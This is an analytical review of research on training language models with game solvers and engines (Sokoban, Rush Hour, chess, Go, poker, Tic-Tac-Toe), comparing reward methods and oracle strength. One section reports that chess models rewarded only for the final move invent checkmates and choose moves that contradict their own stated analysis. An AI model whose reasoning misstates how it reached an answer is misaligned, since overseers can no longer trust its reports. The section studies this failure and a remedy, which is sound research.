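The paper also includes three other trained baselines: plain GRPO, GSPO and GiGPO. GSPO limits each update by the probability of the whole response instead of token by token. GiGPO credits individual moves without a solver, by comparing the results of different attempts that passed through the same position. The table compares CAST with DAPO and with whichever baseline did best in each row.

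| Game and level | Before training | DAPO | Best baseline | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, training level | 44.3 | 71.9 | 72.6 (GSPO) | 77.0 |
| Sokoban, harder | 16.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 (DAPO) | 34.8 |
| Minesweeper, training level | 4.5 | 29.8 | 29.8 (DAPO) | 44.7 |
| Minesweeper, harder | 0.4 | 7.3 | 7.3 (DAPO) | 11.0 |
| Rush Hour, training level | 1.1 | 32.5 | 53.8 (GRPO) | 64.7 |
| Rush Hour, harder | 0.5 | 17.4 | 31.3 (GiGPO) | 39.5 |

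CAST leads in every row, but much of its average lead over DAPO comes from Rush Hour, where DAPO did badly and plain GRPO reached 53.8%. At the training level, CAST's average lead is 17 points over DAPO but about 10 points over the best baseline for each game.

The choice of checkpoint (the saved copy of the model used for testing) also affects the Rush Hour results. Wang and colleagues tested every model at the end of training, but DAPO's success on the game peaked at step 240 of 300 and had dropped by the end. A practitioner would normally keep the best checkpoint, so the final scores probably overstate CAST's advantage on Rush Hour. However, a method that keeps improving until the end of training is easier to use, and that stability may be a real benefit of the solver's score.

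CAST also learned faster. It reached DAPO's best validation score after 120 steps on Sokoban, 200 on Minesweeper and 140 on Rush Hour. DAPO needed 200, 400 and 240 steps respectively, 1.7 to 2 times as many. This comparison uses DAPO's peak score, so the late drop does not affect it.

Wang and colleagues ran the training three times and show the variation between runs on their learning curves, but not in their table of results. The leads in Minesweeper and Rush Hour are large enough to be convincing without it. The 4-point lead over GSPO in Sokoban is the least secure. Wang and colleagues also report testing different weights for the solver's score in Sokoban. With weights above 0.1, success rose quickly, peaked early and then declined, so the model still needed the win-or-lose signal to keep improving.

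### Harder boards and larger models

Training with a solver's grades did little to stop performance from falling on harder boards, where CAST kept 46% of its training-level success and DAPO kept 42%. Wang and colleagues also tested six commercial models by prompting alone. CAST's small agents beat two of them at the training level, Gemini 2.5 Flash (58.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (50.4%), but all six did better than CAST at the harder level. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, won 79.9% at the training level and 64.0% at the harder one. The small agents seem to have become good at a particular size of puzzle more than at the game in general. This is clearest in Minesweeper, where their success fell from 44.7% to 11.0%.

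The harder Sokoban boards have the same size and number of boxes as those on which Yuan and colleagues trained VPR. CAST solved 34.8% of them and VPR solved 28.4%, but no experiment has yet compared the two with the same model and boards, so CAST is not necessarily the better method. Wang and colleagues' starting model already solved 16.8% of such boards, compared with 5.2% for the one in the VPR paper. Their agents could also read the whole history of the game, whereas VPR's saw only the current board. Even their GRPO baseline, which had never trained on three-box boards, solved more than VPR, at 30.5%.

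### The cost of the oracle

The oracle adds very little to training time in either method. VPR's breadth-first search takes about 1.1 seconds per Sokoban update. CAST's solver, which works on smaller boards, takes about 14 milliseconds of a 190-second Sokoban training step. These figures exclude the work of writing a solver for each game.

### Transfer from VPR to reasoning tests

To test whether game training improves other abilities, Yuan and colleagues separately trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, for 100 updates each. The first copy trained only on mathematics problems. The second trained on the same problems plus the three games with an outcome reward, and the third trained on the same problems plus the games with VPR. The tests covered school and competition mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), mixed reasoning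 puzzles (BBH) and broad exam questions (MMLU-Pro).

| Test | Maths only | Maths + GRPO games | Maths + VPR games | VPR minus GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.4 | 91.9 ± 0.5 | 92.5 ± 0.5 | +0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 78.9 | 81.2 ± 1.6 | 81.4 ± 1.4 | +0.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 19.1 | 17.7 ± 4.2 | 22.5 ± 3.6 | +4.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.4 | 17.2 ± 3.7 | 19.7 ± 3.9 | +2.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 35.5 | 38.1 ± 1.5 | 38.2 ± 2.5 | +0.1 |
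| BBH | 43.7 | 54.2 | 58.1 | +3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.6 | 58.9 | 57.0 | −2.0 |
| Average | 49.3 | 51.3 | 52.8 | +1.4 |

The model averaged 29.5% before any training, so mathematics training alone accounts for 20 of the 23 points that the VPR copy gained. Some of those 20 points probably come from learning to finish with a usable answer, since the untrained model scored 7% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

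VPR's advantage over outcome rewards is within the stated spread on MATH-500, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, and slightly larger than the spread on GSM8K and AIME 2024. The AIME scores are averages of 32 runs, so they are steadier than the spread of single runs suggests. But each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a difference of 4.8 points is one or two problems. VPR gained on BBH and lost on MMLU-Pro, but Yuan and colleagues ran each of these once, so neither result has a spread.

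The evidence for some transfer from games of either kind is stronger, but it depends largely on BBH. Adding VPR games to mathematics training raised the BBH score by 14 points, about 60% of the rise in the average. BBH includes puzzles about tracking objects and following directions, which are closer to a game like Sokoban than science questions are.

However, both game-trained copies received the game data in addition to the mathematics, so they had more training material than the mathematics-only copy. Extra reasoning problems of another kind might have helped just as much, and Yuan and colleagues did not control for this. *GameSmith* (2026), a study of training on artificially generated games, is designed to do so by comparing game data with the same amount of non-game reasoning data from the same teacher model. It also includes a comparison with game data stripped of its reasoning.

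### Transfer to household tasks and online shopping

Both papers also tested their models, without further training, on two simulated tasks that require a series of actions. In ALFWorld, the model reads descriptions of rooms and carries out household instructions, such as heating an object and putting it on a table. In WebShop, it searches an online store for a product that meets certain requirements. A near match earns a partial score, but a purchase counts as a success only if it meets every requirement.

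In the VPR experiment, the copy trained with VPR games completed 16.1% of ALFWorld tasks, with a spread of 2.9 points. The copy trained with outcome-reward games completed 11.0%, and the copy trained on mathematics alone completed 11.6%. The 5-point difference between VPR and outcome rewards exceeds the spread and corresponds to about seven of the 134 tasks. On WebShop, VPR raised the partial score from 32.8 to 42.0, well outside the spread. The model got closer to the right product but almost never bought it. Its complete success rate was 1.3% with VPR and 0.6% with outcome rewards, compared with 0.9% before any training, and these differences lie within the spread.

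Wang and colleagues tested the agents that had each trained on a single game and no mathematics. The untrained model completed 30.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 18.8% of WebShop tasks. Both rates are much higher than any in the VPR experiment, which suggests that instruction tuning matters more for such tasks than either kind of game training. The table compares the agents that trained with and without the solver's score.

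| Game in training | ALFWorld, DAPO | ALFWorld, CAST | WebShop, DAPO | WebShop, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 37.3 | 38.4 | 17.5 | 23.2 |
| Minesweeper | 35.2 | 33.9 | 18.8 | 25.1 |
| Rush Hour | 18.6 | 41.4 | 13.6 | 19.7 |
| Average | 30.4 | 37.9 | 16.6 | 22.7 |

CAST's average lead over DAPO on ALFWorld comes entirely from agents trained on Rush Hour, where DAPO's performance fell late in training. After training on Sokoban or Minesweeper, the two methods are about equal. Skill at the training game also predicts transfer poorly. The GSPO agent won only 24.8% of its Rush Hour games but completed 40.0% of ALFWorld tasks.

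The WebShop result is more consistent, with CAST leading DAPO by about 6 points whichever of the three games the agent trained on. On average, each of the four baselines scored slightly below the untrained model, while CAST scored 4 points above it. Wang and colleagues don't report the spread of these scores, but such a consistent gap is hard to attribute to chance.

Wang and colleagues offer one transcript as an illustration. The task was to buy a solid-wood sofa table in walnut for under $260. The untrained model bought a brown table that did not come in walnut. The agent trained on Sokoban rejected a metal-framed table, searched again, and selected the walnut option on a suitable one before buying it. Wang and colleagues link this to planning habits from Sokoban, where a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The transcript does not fully fit that explanation, because after selecting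 walnut, the agent concluded that the click had changed nothing and bought the table as the best it could find. A single chosen example also cannot establish why the scores rose.

### The missing comparison with imitation

Wang and colleagues object that copying a solver's moves leaves a model unprepared for its own mistakes. Neither paper tests this objection, because neither includes a model that simply copies the moves.

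Copying would be much faster, because the model could train on the solver's games without generating its own attempts, which is the slowest part of collecting data in CAST. If imitation also reached 28% on Sokoban, VPR would be a slow way to get the same result. The existing baselines don't rule this out, because none of them had access to the solver. Comparing VPR with them shows that information from a solver helps, but not that a reward is the best way to provide it.

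The nearest available evidence comes from *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the results of game searches. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, raised its win rate in unfamiliar games from 15% to 20% but reduced its share of legal moves in those games from 65% to 35%. OPSD, another way of training on search results, raised the win rate from 15% to 45%. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 30.3 with supervised fine-tuning and to 36.6 with OPSD.

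The drop in legal moves supports Wang and colleagues' doubts about imitation, since the model did badly in situations its examples didn't cover. But this evidence comes from OPSD rather than VPR or CAST, and the win rates are from games outside the training set. Imitation could do considerably better on the training games, where VPR and CAST have their largest gains.

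## Why does a very strong game engine not by itself produce a strong player?

Exact solvers helped small models considerably in Sokoban and Rush Hour. Chess is a harder test, and a weak oracle can't explain poor results there, because the engine Stockfish plays far better than any human and can score every legal move in a position. Language models trained on such scores have improved, but they still solve far fewer chess puzzles than a good human player.

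### A plateau at about a quarter of the puzzles

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three open models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B) on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. Each puzzle has one winning sequence of moves. Each model received the position and a list of legal moves, wrote out some reasoning, and chose a move. GRPO then compared eight answers to the same position.

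The experiments used two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution move and 0 for any other. The graded reward was the estimated probability of winning after the move, so a good second choice earned nearly as much as the best one. These estimates came from a 270-million-parameter network trained on 15 billion position-move pairs scored by Stockfish. The network is itself a strong player, with an Elo rating of 2299, and solves 95.4% of puzzles.

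The test used 10,000 new puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move. The graded reward generally worked better than the sparse reward, with which Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B failed completely. The graded reward also beat supervised fine-tuning on the solution moves. The VPR and CAST papers don't include this comparison with imitation. But every model levelled off at 25–30%, whereas a chess model with an Elo rating of 1800 solves 66.5%.

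A later study reports a score about twice as high, but the two results may reflect much the same level of skill. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward network and a similar prompt with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which then found the right move in 51% of puzzle positions. That figure scores single moves rather than whole puzzles. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 51% of the time would complete only about 26% of puzzles with two moves to find.

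Hwang and colleagues first suspected that the models reasoned badly, so they fine-tuned two of them on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models wrote fuller analyses, but their performance plateaued at a similar level, and Llama3.1-8B did worse than before.

Hwang and colleagues then tested what the models knew about chess before reinforcement learning. Given a position and up to five legal moves, none of six models ever wrote down the resulting position correctly. The instruction-tuned versions chose the better of two moves 52–54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that pretraining had included too little chess, and that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has.

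The zero on the first test probably exaggerates the problem. The model had to write the position in FEN, a compact one-line code, and a single wrong character makes the answer wrong. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* that language models have trouble reading FEN because of how they split text into tokens. A failure with the notation can therefore look like ignorance of the game. But the diagnosis has other support, since the models also learned nothing meaningful when Hwang and colleagues removed the list of legal moves from the prompt.

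The amount of feedback matters too. Hwang and colleagues trained each language model for 150 updates, one pass through the data, which comes to about 154,000 scored answers. The reward network learned from 15 billion scored moves, roughly 100,000 times as many. Its playing strength shows that a network a tenth the size of the smallest language model can hold the necessary knowledge, so model size is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

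### Groups without signal

Even with a perfect grader, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a position when all eight of its answers earn the same reward.

With a sparse reward, often none of the answers in a group is rewarded. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers at each of 100,000 positions from two untrained models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct produced the solution move in 5.7% of its answers and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 8.9%. Random guessing would succeed about 3.7% of the time, since Kim and colleagues count 27 legal moves in an average puzzle position. If each model were equally likely to succeed at every position, about 62% of the 3B model's groups of eight and 47% of the 7B model's would contain no solution move. Both shares would be higher in practice, because a model's successes cluster on the easier positions.

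A graded reward gives a signal whenever the sampled moves differ in quality, but it can't reward a move the model doesn't play. Suppose a position has a winning move worth 0.95, a quiet move worth 0.55 and a blunder worth 0.20. The model plays the quiet move six times and the blunder twice. The quiet move then gets an advantage of +0.58 and the blunder −1.73. Training makes the quiet move more likely, even though the engine rates the winning move far higher. If the model had played the quiet move all eight times, it would have learned nothing from the position.

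Even when the model does sample the best move, a rare move gains slowly. Treat the choice of move as one draw from a softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. If $z_a$ is the raw score for move $a$ and $J$ is the expected reward, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a).$$

The average push toward a move is its advantage multiplied by the probability that the model already plays it. A move with an advantage of +0.5 gets a push of 0.005 if the model plays it 1% of the time, and 0.15 if it plays it 30% of the time. A learner with a little skill can therefore improve quickly under the same grader that barely helps a beginner.

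GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a further problem with graded rewards. If four moves score 0.51 and four score 0.50, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as they would be for scores of 0.9 and 0.1. A group of almost equally mediocre moves therefore produces a full-sized update from a difference that may be too small to matter.

Some researchers also reward simpler achievements. *ChessArena*, a 2025 test bed for chess-playing language models, adds up separate rewards for a correctly formatted answer, a legal move and one of Stockfish's top moves. The first two rewards give some signal in groups that contain no good move, but that signal can only teach the model to produce legal, well-formatted answers. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) shows that a model can learn to play legal moves more often without choosing better ones. Across its four training recipes, the share of legal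 moves ranged from 38% with imitation alone to 61% with the best use of reinforcement learning. The model also stopped announcing checkmates that did not exist. But it chose Stockfish's top move in only 9–10% of positions under every recipe.

### Making the model try other moves

If the learner keeps sampling the same few moves, one remedy is to take those moves away. Zhang and colleagues call their method verbalized action masking, or VAM. The prompt lists the moves the model may choose from, and any other answer earns a fixed penalty. Training on a position then proceeds as follows:

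1. The model gives eight answers, choosing from the full list of legal moves.
2. If one of them is the engine's best move, sampling stops.
3. Otherwise, the program deletes every valid move the model has just tried from the list and asks for eight more answers.
4. This continues for at most four rounds, and GRPO treats each round as a separate group.

Without VAM, a model that keeps proposing the same three moves would see scores for only those three. VAM makes it consider new moves in each round, which gives it a better chance of reaching the winning move. The model could still miss that move, because four rounds of three moves cover only 12 of perhaps 30.

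Zhang and colleagues trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 100,000 positions. In their learning curves, VAM was ahead of plain GRPO at both sizes with the same number of sampled answers, and the 3B model trained with VAM overtook the 7B model trained with GRPO. The engine and its scores were the same, so this gain came from changing which moves the learner tried.

VAM's advantage over GRPO carried over to complete games against Stockfish at its lowest skill setting, where VAM lost fewer centipawns per move on average, as measured with a stronger Stockfish. For these games, VAM trained on positions from its own play against the engine. This gave better results in full games than training on a fixed set of puzzles, but worse results on puzzles. So the positions used in training matter as well as the moves, and puzzle accuracy is an imperfect guide to playing strength.

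Both GRPO and VAM also beat a supervised baseline, but the baseline was a weak form of imitation. It used only answers in which the untrained model had already found the solution move, so it lacked examples of solutions that the model couldn't find but an engine could have supplied.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the notation, which may have made their task harder than Hwang and colleagues' task. Standard chess notation marks check with "+" and checkmate with "#", so a list of legal moves shows the answer to any checkmate-in-one puzzle. Zhang and colleagues used a notation that gives only the starting and finishing squares. Hwang and colleagues had found that models learned much less with this notation, and suggested that this was because it is rarer in pretraining data. The lack of check and checkmate marks might also explain the result, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

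### Teaching the game before rewarding it

Another response is to raise the learner's skill first, so that it samples good moves often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Tang and colleagues do this with a method they call master distillation. Stockfish finds the best line of play for each puzzle but doesn't explain it. A general language model, Gemini 3 Flash, receives this line and the puzzle's themes and difficulty as hints, and writes a short explanation as though it were discovering the solution. The student model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, learns to reproduce about 39,000 of these explanations without seeing the hints. It then trains by reinforcement learning on a separate set of puzzles, with a reward of 1 for Stockfish's move and 0 for any other.

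The student's accuracy began near zero. It found the correct first move in 40.9% of 900 test puzzles after supervised training and in 48.1% after reinforcement learning. The 7.2-point gain from reinforcement learning is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy rose by 14 points on beginner puzzles and by 9 on both intermediate and advanced ones. On expert puzzles it fell from 26% to 22%, which Tang and colleagues attribute to unreliable explanations of hard positions. That is plausible, but there were only 100 expert puzzles, so a four-point drop could easily be due to chance.

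Most of the improvement came from the supervised stage. Accuracy after that stage rose from 20.1% with about 8,000 examples to 29.7% with 16,000 and 40.9% with 39,000, which may explain why the 1,000 reasoning examples in the earlier study had so little effect. The style of the explanations also mattered, since accuracy with 8,000 examples dropped from 20.1% to 16.3% when Gemini did not have to write as if it were discovering the solution. The main experiments do not include a student trained on the same engine moves without explanations, so they don't show how much the explanations add.

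Tang and colleagues also tried giving half a point for a wrong move that started or finished on the right square. Accuracy fell to 39.3%, below its level before reinforcement learning began. A move that shares a square with the best one may still be a blunder, so the partial credit made the reward less sparse but added little information about the quality of the move. The graded rewards in the other chess studies avoid this problem because they measure winning chances.

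The final model beat Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 40.8% on the same test. Gemini wrote the explanations, but the correct moves came from Stockfish, so the final model did not surpass its oracle. It also scored well below the strongest general models in the comparison. GPT-5 scored 76.7%, though it used an average of 12,193 tokens per puzzle, compared with 178 for the final model.

Tang and colleagues call the supervised stage a prerequisite, because a model that never solves a puzzle gets no signal from a binary reward. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that whether it is needed depends on the set-up. Qwen3-4B reached 52.6% on single moves through reinforcement learning alone, with a graded reward and standard notation that marks check and mate. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored zero throughout without supervised training, but all of its answers broke the required format, so the score doesn't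 measure its chess ability. After supervised training, reinforcement learning raised its score from 12.8% to 51.4%.

Work on Go also uses most of its data in the first stage. Ma, Li and colleagues (*Mixing Expert Knowledge*, 2026) trained the model LoGos with KataGo, a Go engine that uses Monte Carlo tree search. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10 million positions annotated by KataGo, 100,000 human commentaries, and general reasoning examples from mathematics and programming. The fine-tuned model could discuss a position fluently but did not apply what it had learned about good moves, so they then trained it with GRPO.

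The reward is up to 1 for KataGo's first choice, up to 0.8 for its second or third, and up to 0.6 for the rest of its top ten. Within each of these bands, the model earns more for a stronger move and for estimating its winning chances accurately. Any other correctly formatted answer earns 0.1. The 7B version of LoGos scored 88.1% on a test of 1,000 positions, compared with 1.4% for the base model. Ma and colleagues describe its play as comparable to human professionals' and support this with games against other Go programs.

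The test behind the 88.1% is lenient because it accepts any of KataGo's candidate moves, and a program designed to imitate beginners scores 67.4% on it. Even so, the best general model in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 34.3%. The result is good evidence that a language model can learn a great deal from an engine when it is first trained on millions of annotated positions. It is much weaker evidence that the reward contributed, because the engine also supplied the supervised data.

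*Xiangqi-R1* (2025) applies a similar recipe to xiangqi (Chinese chess). It trains a model first on 5.1 million examples of positions and moves, then on 52,900 with written analysis, and finally with GRPO on 52,800 positions with a value for every legal move. The first stage has almost 100 times as many examples as the last. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varies the amount of chess data in pretraining, drawing on a collection of human games with 54 billion tokens. Its reinforcement learning stage rewards only a completely correct line of moves, which makes prior knowledge especially important.

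### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the move

An engine that scores only the final move does not check what the model writes before that move. To measure the consequences, Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 10,000 Stockfish analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis lists three candidate moves, gives the winning chances after each, and ends with the best one. A simple program can find these statements and compare them with the engine's output.

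They then trained the models in two ways. One used the graded reward for the move alone. The other, verifiable process supervision or VPS, added a reward for the accuracy of seven kinds of statement:

- the winning chances
- the advantage measured in pawns
- the likely continuation
- whether the move captures a piece
- whether it gives check
- whether it forces mate
- whether the final choice is the move that the analysis rated highest

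The weights shift during training toward the kinds of statements the model still gets wrong. The table compares results for two models with about eight billion parameters.

| Model | Training | Correct move | Average error in winning chances | Final move matches own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then move reward | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
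| Qwen3-8B | Then VPS | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then move reward | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then VPS | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

When the reward depended only on the move, accuracy more than doubled, but the reasoning became much less sound. In Kim and colleagues' published examples, models trained this way invent forced checkmates, describe different moves in nearly identical words, and choose moves because the notation contains a "#". With VPS, the models found the right move just as often, and their statements became more accurate than before reinforcement learning.

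Kim and colleagues interpret the 31.2% for the Llama model as showing that nearly 70% of its moves contradict its own analysis. This is probably too strong, because the scoring also counts a 100-point error whenever a model omits the winning chances for a move. Qwen3-4B, trained on the move reward, had an average error of exactly 100 points and a consistency of zero, which suggests that it had stopped stating winning chances altogether. The move reward gave it no incentive to keep stating them. The Llama model's results likely mix omissions with real contradictions.

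Another test examined whether the written analysis influences the model's final move. Kim and colleagues altered the winning chances in the model's text so that a different candidate move had the highest, then let the model finish. The final move changed in 94% of positions under VPS, but in only 42% under the move reward. The text seems to affect the choice of move far more when training has rewarded its accuracy.

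The extra checks added only about 20 seconds to a training step of 610 seconds, because Stockfish had analysed the positions in advance. But they barely improved play. The estimated Elo rating rose from 1670 to 1706 for Qwen3-8B and from 1670 to 1744 for the Llama model, while accuracy rose by less than half a point. The statements about likely continuations remained mostly wrong, even though they carried the largest weight. Predicting a continuation requires looking several moves ahead, which the engine does by search.

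The loss of soundness also occurs outside chess. On school mathematics problems, a reward for the final answer raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 45% to 76%, but the share of solutions whose reasoning led to the stated answer fell from 82% to 62%. With VPS, accuracy was again 76% and that share rose to 89%.

### When the best play is a mixture

Poker adds a difficulty that chess and Go don't have, because a solver's strategy is often random. *PokerBench* (2025) explains that a poker solver computes a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In a given situation, that strategy might be to bet 60% of the time and check 40%, so that the opponent can't infer the player's cards from the action.

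*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) introduces ToolPoker, which rewards a language model for choosing the same action as a solver. Suppose the solver's action is drawn at random from a strategy that bets 60% of the time and takes one other action 40% of the time. A model that always bets matches the solver 60% of the time, while a model that copies the strategy matches it only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$). The reward therefore favours always betting, which an observant opponent can exploit. Scoring each action by its value wouldn't solve this, because the actions mixed in an unexploitable strategy are equally valuable, and the scores would be the same whatever proportions the model used.

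ToolPoker also differs from the chess studies in that the model can consult a solver while it plays. A second part of its reward is the share of these requests that succeed. Strong play from such a system would show that the model can use a solver, but not necessarily that it has learned poker from one. *SpinGPT* (2025) is closer to the chess studies in its training method. It fine-tunes an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on professional play and then trains it further on hands generated by a solver.

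*PokerSkill* (2026) uses neither training nor a solver. Human experts wrote a library of poker rules, and a program selects those relevant to the current hand and limits the model to reasonable actions. The paper reports that neither the rules nor the language models play well alone, but together they compete with solver-based systems. As in chess, knowledge of the game and a shorter list of moves seem to make up for much of what a general model lacks.

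### The strongest helper may not be the best one

The chess studies generally used a very strong grader. Earlier work on mathematical reasoning gives a reason to question that choice. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposed scoring each step of a solution by how much it changes a prover's chance of finishing correctly. The prover is a separate policy that continues from the learner's partial solution.

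A very strong prover can be uninformative because it can recover from almost any step. It might finish correctly 99% of the time after a useful step and 98% of the time after a useless one. A very weak prover fails after both, so its results don't distinguish them. A prover that succeeds 60% of the time after the useful step and 30% after the useless one gives a much clearer signal. *Rewarding Progress* formalizes this with two conditions. The prover's scores must vary across the steps the learner takes, and they must not conflict too much with what helps the learner. A prover weaker than the learner can meet both conditions. In the experiments, rewards of this kind improved accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards and needed about a fifth as many samples.

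The same problem can arise with a chess engine's winning chances. Kim and colleagues convert Stockfish's score $c$, in centipawns, with a formula from the chess site Lichess that simplifies to

$$\text{winning chances} = \frac{100\%}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}.$$

Losing a pawn lowers the expected result from 50% to 41% in an even position, but only from 97.5% to 96.5% when the player is already ten pawns ahead. The second loss hardly matters for a strong engine, but a learner that often blunders may need the extra material to win.

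A very strong helper can still be informative, depending on what it measures. A perfect Sokoban solver succeeds after any move that leaves the puzzle solvable, so its chance of success would not distinguish a good step from a wasted one. CAST instead measures the distance to a solution, which changes with every wasted step.

None of the chess studies trained the same learner with graders of different strengths, so the finding from mathematics remains untested in chess. Shortening an engine's search would not be a clean test, since it also makes the scores less accurate. The nearest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who compared models for writing the explanations. With 8,000 examples, the stronger Gemini 3 Pro produced a student that scored 22.8%, while the best result from a Gemini 3 Flash set of that size was 20.1%. But the Gemini models wrote text for the student to imitate and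 did not score its moves, so a stronger model may be better for explaining even if it is not better for grading.

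## What happens to the policy when the search budget is cut?

In the first version of the VPR paper, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Tic-Tac-Toe with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) as the oracle. They varied the oracle's strength by running 100, 1,000 or 10,000 simulations before it judged a move, and rewarded the model for choosing the move with the highest value estimate. With 100 simulations, the model played worse after training than before.

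### One game, three budgets

The trained models played without the oracle against a strong MCTS opponent. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so 0 is the best return a player can expect against such an opponent. The table also gives the average score on the seven reasoning tests used in the revised paper. The last two rows are baselines without tree search. One rewards only the result of the game, and the other scores a move by having the model continue the game from there.

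| Training | Return moving first | Return moving second | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.31 | −0.35 | 60.92 |
| VPR, 100 simulations | −0.48 | −0.52 | 58.48 |
| VPR, 1,000 simulations | −0.13 | −0.15 | 61.86 |
| VPR, 10,000 simulations | −0.09 | −0.11 | 62.16 |
| Outcome reward | −0.18 | −0.21 | 61.21 |
| Monte Carlo process reward | −0.11 | −0.20 | 61.30 |

If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and wins against this opponent are rare, the return is roughly minus the share of games lost. Under these assumptions, the untrained model lost about a third of its games, the model trained with 100 simulations lost half, and the one trained with 10,000 lost a tenth. Nearly all of the improvement came from raising the budget from 100 to 1,000 simulations. That increase also made VPR worth using, since VPR did far worse than a plain outcome reward with 100 simulations and slightly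 better with 1,000.

Training with the weakest oracle lowered the return by 0.17 from the untrained model's, a drop too large to be luck in the test games. Even if each return is averaged over only 128 games, the drop is nearly three times its standard error, and it appears whether the model moves first or second. The two larger budgets differ by only 0.04, about one standard error, so that difference could be chance.

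The reasoning scores follow the same order, but they are less certain. The gap between the two larger budgets is 0.30 points, while a single AIME problem is worth almost half a point on the average. The 100-simulation model lost 2.4 points, twice the gain with the best oracle. Surprisingly, inaccurate grading in Tic-Tac-Toe damaged the model's mathematics and science. One possible explanation is that training changes the whole model, so many updates toward inconsistent targets can disturb abilities unrelated to the game.

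The evidence is thin. It covers one game and three budgets, and Yuan and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the returns would vary if a second model were trained with the same oracle. The revised paper omits both the budget experiment and Tic-Tac-Toe. It tests oracle quality by flipping correct labels at random, which produces a different kind of error than stopping a search early.

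### Eleven simulations per move

A simplified calculation, which is not part of the paper, suggests why 100 simulations are too few. An average over few simulated games is unreliable. If the search divides $N$ simulations evenly among $k$ legal moves, and the results of single games have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of each move's estimate is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N/k}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}}.$$

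Tic-Tac-Toe has nine opening moves. When both sides play at random, the first player wins 58% of games, loses 29% and draws 13%. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the standard deviation of the score is about 0.9. With 100 simulations, each opening gets about 11 games, so the standard error of its estimated value is 0.27. The error falls to 0.09 with 1,000 simulations and 0.03 with 10,000.

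Whether an error of 0.27 matters depends on how far apart the moves' values are. Suppose the first player has opened in the centre. A corner reply holds the draw, while an edge reply loses against correct play, so the true values for the second player are 0 and −1. But if both sides move at random from then on, the second player averages −0.43 after the corner reply and −0.57 after the edge reply. A random opponent usually fails to punish the mistake, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.14.

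With 100 simulations spread over the eight replies, the noise is larger than that difference. One of the four losing replies then has the highest estimate about 22% of the time. This happens less than 2% of the time with 1,000 simulations and almost never with 10,000. These rates fit the table, where most of the benefit was present by 1,000 simulations, but one position cannot explain the whole result.

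Real MCTS does not divide its simulations evenly. Its selection rule adds a bonus to each move, scaled by the constant $c$, that is larger for moves with fewer simulations. With $c = 1$, a move that has had 11 of 100 simulations gets a bonus of 0.65. That is more than the typical difference between two moves' averages, so the search stays fairly spread out and the even split is a reasonable approximation. A move with 1,111 of 10,000 simulations gets a bonus of only 0.09. At 10,000 simulations, the search has concentrated on the moves that did well and estimates their values more precisely than the even split implies.

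With a smaller constant, the search would commit earlier, and at 100 simulations it might abandon a good move after two or three unlucky games. The README in Yuan and colleagues' published code names the Tic-Tac-Toe training script but does not list the search settings. The percentages above are therefore for a simple search of the same general kind, and the actual oracle may have made more or fewer errors.

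The formula also shows that a budget of a thousand simulations may be ample for one game but nearly useless for another. A full Go board has 361 opening moves and Tic-Tac-Toe has nine, so a search that divides its simulations evenly among the moves would need about 40 times as many in Go for the same precision.

### When the simulated players are too weak

Running more simulations removes noise, but the average can still be wrong because the simulated players play poorly. Another Tic-Tac-Toe position shows how wrong it can be. The first player holds two opposite corners, the second player holds the centre, and it is the second player's turn. If the second player takes one of the remaining corners, this threatens a line, but the first player blocks in the last corner, which creates two threats at once and wins. Taking an edge instead holds the draw.

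Random play ranks these moves in the wrong order. The second player averages +0.17 after the losing corner move and +0.10 after the drawing edge move. The corner move looks better because a first player who moves at random blocks only one time in five. If a program judged the position only by random games, extra games would make it more confident in the wrong answer.

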